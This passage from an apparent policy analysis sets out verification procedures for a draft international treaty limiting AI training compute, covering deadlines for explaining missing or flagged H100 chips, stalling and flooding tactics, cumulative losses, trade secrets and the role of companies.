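A few machines cause many of the faults, but these figures treat every flag as a separate problem. Three of the 63 servers in Lablup's cluster accounted for more than half of the times operators held a server back. At Meta, seven machines caused 37 interruptions through corrupted calculations. An operator could avoid many cases by replacing a machine after its second flag.

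### How long an answer can take

Ten days is a reasonable deadline for answering a question about one chip, but whether it is reasonable for 2,000 chips depends on what they could be used for in that time.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8, a low-precision number format. Scher and colleagues call it realistic but optimistic to assume that training achieves half of the maximum speed. At that rate one chip would need

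10²⁴ ÷ (0.5 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 11,700 days.

The banned run therefore takes about 11,700 chip-days, however many chips share the work. The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ operations and requires approval for any run above 10²², which far fewer chips could reach:

| Time available | H100s needed for 10²⁴ | For 10²³ | For 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2,340 | 234 | 23 |
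| 10 days | 1,170 | 117 | 12 |
| 60 days | 195 | 20 | 2 |

The number of unexplained chips should therefore set the deadline, which should also account for the time before anyone noticed the problem. Under the draft, countries update their chip registers at least every 90 days. If 130 H100s disappeared just after one update, someone could use them to complete a banned run by the time the next update was due.

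One possible rule is that unexplained chips should not have had time for more than a tenth of a banned run, or 1,170 chip-days, when the answer is due. If the verifier last confirmed the whereabouts of *N* chips *s* days ago, the deadline in days is

*D* = 1,170 ÷ *N* − *s*, up to a maximum of 10.

If 200 chips stopped reporting yesterday, the operator has just under five days to explain. If 300 chips are missing and an inspector last saw them 30 days ago, they could already have done 9,000 chip-days of work, and *D* is negative. In that case, inspectors visit on 24 hours' notice and hear the explanation on site. For a single missing chip, the operator gets the full ten days, because even over all 94 days of the procedure that chip could do less than 1 percent of a banned run.

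Isolating a chip pauses the operator's deadline, because a chip that is switched off and sealed cannot compute. An operator who needs three more weeks to find a record can take them by going without the chip for that time. Nobody can isolate a missing chip, so its deadline is not paused.

The choice of a tenth is arbitrary, and the deadline depends heavily on the limit in the agreement. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, completing a banned run in five days would take about 234,000 H100s. Faster chips would count as several H100s each, while chips scattered over slow connections would probably achieve less than half their maximum speed.

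The clock also measures only training. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to catch. A few chips might do harm that way within hours, so an agreement with such a ban might have to require operators to isolate suspicious machines first and explain afterwards.

### Stalling and flooding

A government could stall by answering every question on the last day with a few more documents. The procedure limits the delay by allowing only one inadequate answer before the operator loses the use of the chip or inspectors come to look for it. A government that refuses either step has broken an unambiguous rule, and the case goes directly to the political body.

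A determined government could still refuse, as Russia did when it stopped attending the New START commission. But the other members would know about the refusal within about two weeks of the first flag. If hundreds of chips were missing, they could know within days under the rule on negative deadlines.

Honest investigations can be slow too. Salpekar and colleagues report that tracing corrupted calculations took from several hours to multiple days. Fourteen days should be enough for most joint examinations, and the chip can safely stay under seal if the examiners need longer.

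Either side could also flood the process. An operator might set off hundreds of alarms to hide a real one, while a verifier might ask hundreds of pointless questions to disrupt a rival's data centres. If faults were independent, a country that expected 500 flags a year would rarely have more than about 550, so a deliberate flood would stand out.

However, faults often have a common cause. At Meta, a bug in the built-in software of some storage drives caused a growing number of failures. The verifier should look for a shared cause like this before it suspects a trick. It can examine 300 chips with the same defect as one case, though all 300 would still count toward the clock.

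If flags exceed an agreed rate and nobody finds the reason, the operator should take the worst-affected servers out of service. A cheater who flooded the verifier with flags would then lose computing capacity, though so would an honest operator with a bad batch of sensors. The agreement could also set a yearly quota on questions the verifier asks without being prompted by an alarm.

### Small losses that add up

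A procedure that assesses each loss separately would miss a patient cheater who loses two chips in one place and three in another, each time with a plausible excuse.

Missing chips are a greater danger than flagged ones, because a flagged chip can't end up in a secret cluster. If nobody can explain the flag, the chip stays under seal until the commission closes the case, and then the operator destroys it under supervision. The verifier should therefore keep a running total of each country's missing chips, and subtract a chip only when it turns up or someone proves it was destroyed.

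The draft treaty allows clusters with the computing power of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size would need two years to complete a banned run, so extra checks could sensibly begin at 16 missing chips. The verifier could use the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose, which give an owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send in chips specified by serial number. A reserve stock would supply temporary replacements. At 100 missing chips, which could complete a banned run in 117 days, the commission would consider all the missing chips together as a single case.

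The extra checks would fall most heavily on large countries. At the base rates, a country with ten million chips would have about 200 commission cases a year. If each case were a missing chip, the country would pass the 16-chip mark in its first month, perhaps without any cheating.

The threshold should not rise with the size of the country, since 200 hidden chips are equally dangerous anywhere. They could complete a banned training run in about two months while using only about 0.2 megawatts, far below the roughly 10 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten give as the limit of reliable satellite detection. A country with that many chips would have to accept regular checks as normal.

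### Trade secrets

Operators will worry that an investigation could expose their models or customers. Most questions would be about hardware, and shipping papers, battery readings and photographs of a seal would answer them. Switching off a chip also clears its working memory, so examiners would not find a model there.

That protection also removes evidence of what the chip was doing. The hashed traffic records could supply that evidence, because an auditor could later have the underlying data checked in a secure facility. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their recording device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Until someone builds and tests such a system, the verifier may be able to establish that a chip is intact but not what it was used for.

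A list of flags is itself sensitive because competitors could learn from it how many chips a company runs and how often they break. The verifier should keep the list confidential and publish only national totals.

Military data centres are harder. The draft treaty would allow sensitive sites to have more automated checks and less foreign access, but rivals will worry about these sites most. Isolation helps because the operator can hand over a sealed chip without letting anyone into the building. It doesn't help when chips are missing. A government would then have to choose between allowing a visit with many items shrouded and having an unexplained loss on its record.

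### When companies hold the facts

Treaties bind governments, but companies own most of the chips and keep the logs. To resolve a single anomaly, a government might need records from the data centre's owner, the customer who rented the chips, the manufacturer and the carrier.

The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault can be spread across several organizations. On Lablup's cluster, five organizations shared one monitoring system and had to work together to diagnose a storage problem that appeared only when about 60 servers ran at once. A government that began looking for the right people only after it received a question would struggle to answer within ten days.

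Governments would therefore need domestic laws beforehand. A licence to run governed chips could require the company to keep the logs, name a person on duty and answer its own government within five days. The government would then have five days to check the answer. Existing rules may not go this far. Avellar and Grunewald point out that general American record-keeping rules for exports do not cover inventory logs, although one programme for approved data centres requires both the logs and twice-yearly reports.

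The manufacturer will often know the most about a fault, but it may not be neutral. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, so Chinese examiners would have good reason to test its explanations themselves. They can do so with the untouched chip from the same batch. If Nvidia says a sensor fails below a certain voltage, both sides can lower the voltage on that chip and check whether the sensor fails.

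A government should not be able to excuse a missing answer by blaming a company. If the company refuses to cooperate, the government can report the refusal and isolate the chips itself, which gives it time to use its courts and police.

Chips that have moved abroad need a further rule, or two governments could each refer the verifier to the other. The country that last registered a chip should be responsible for answering the verifier's questions about it until another country confirms that it has the chip.
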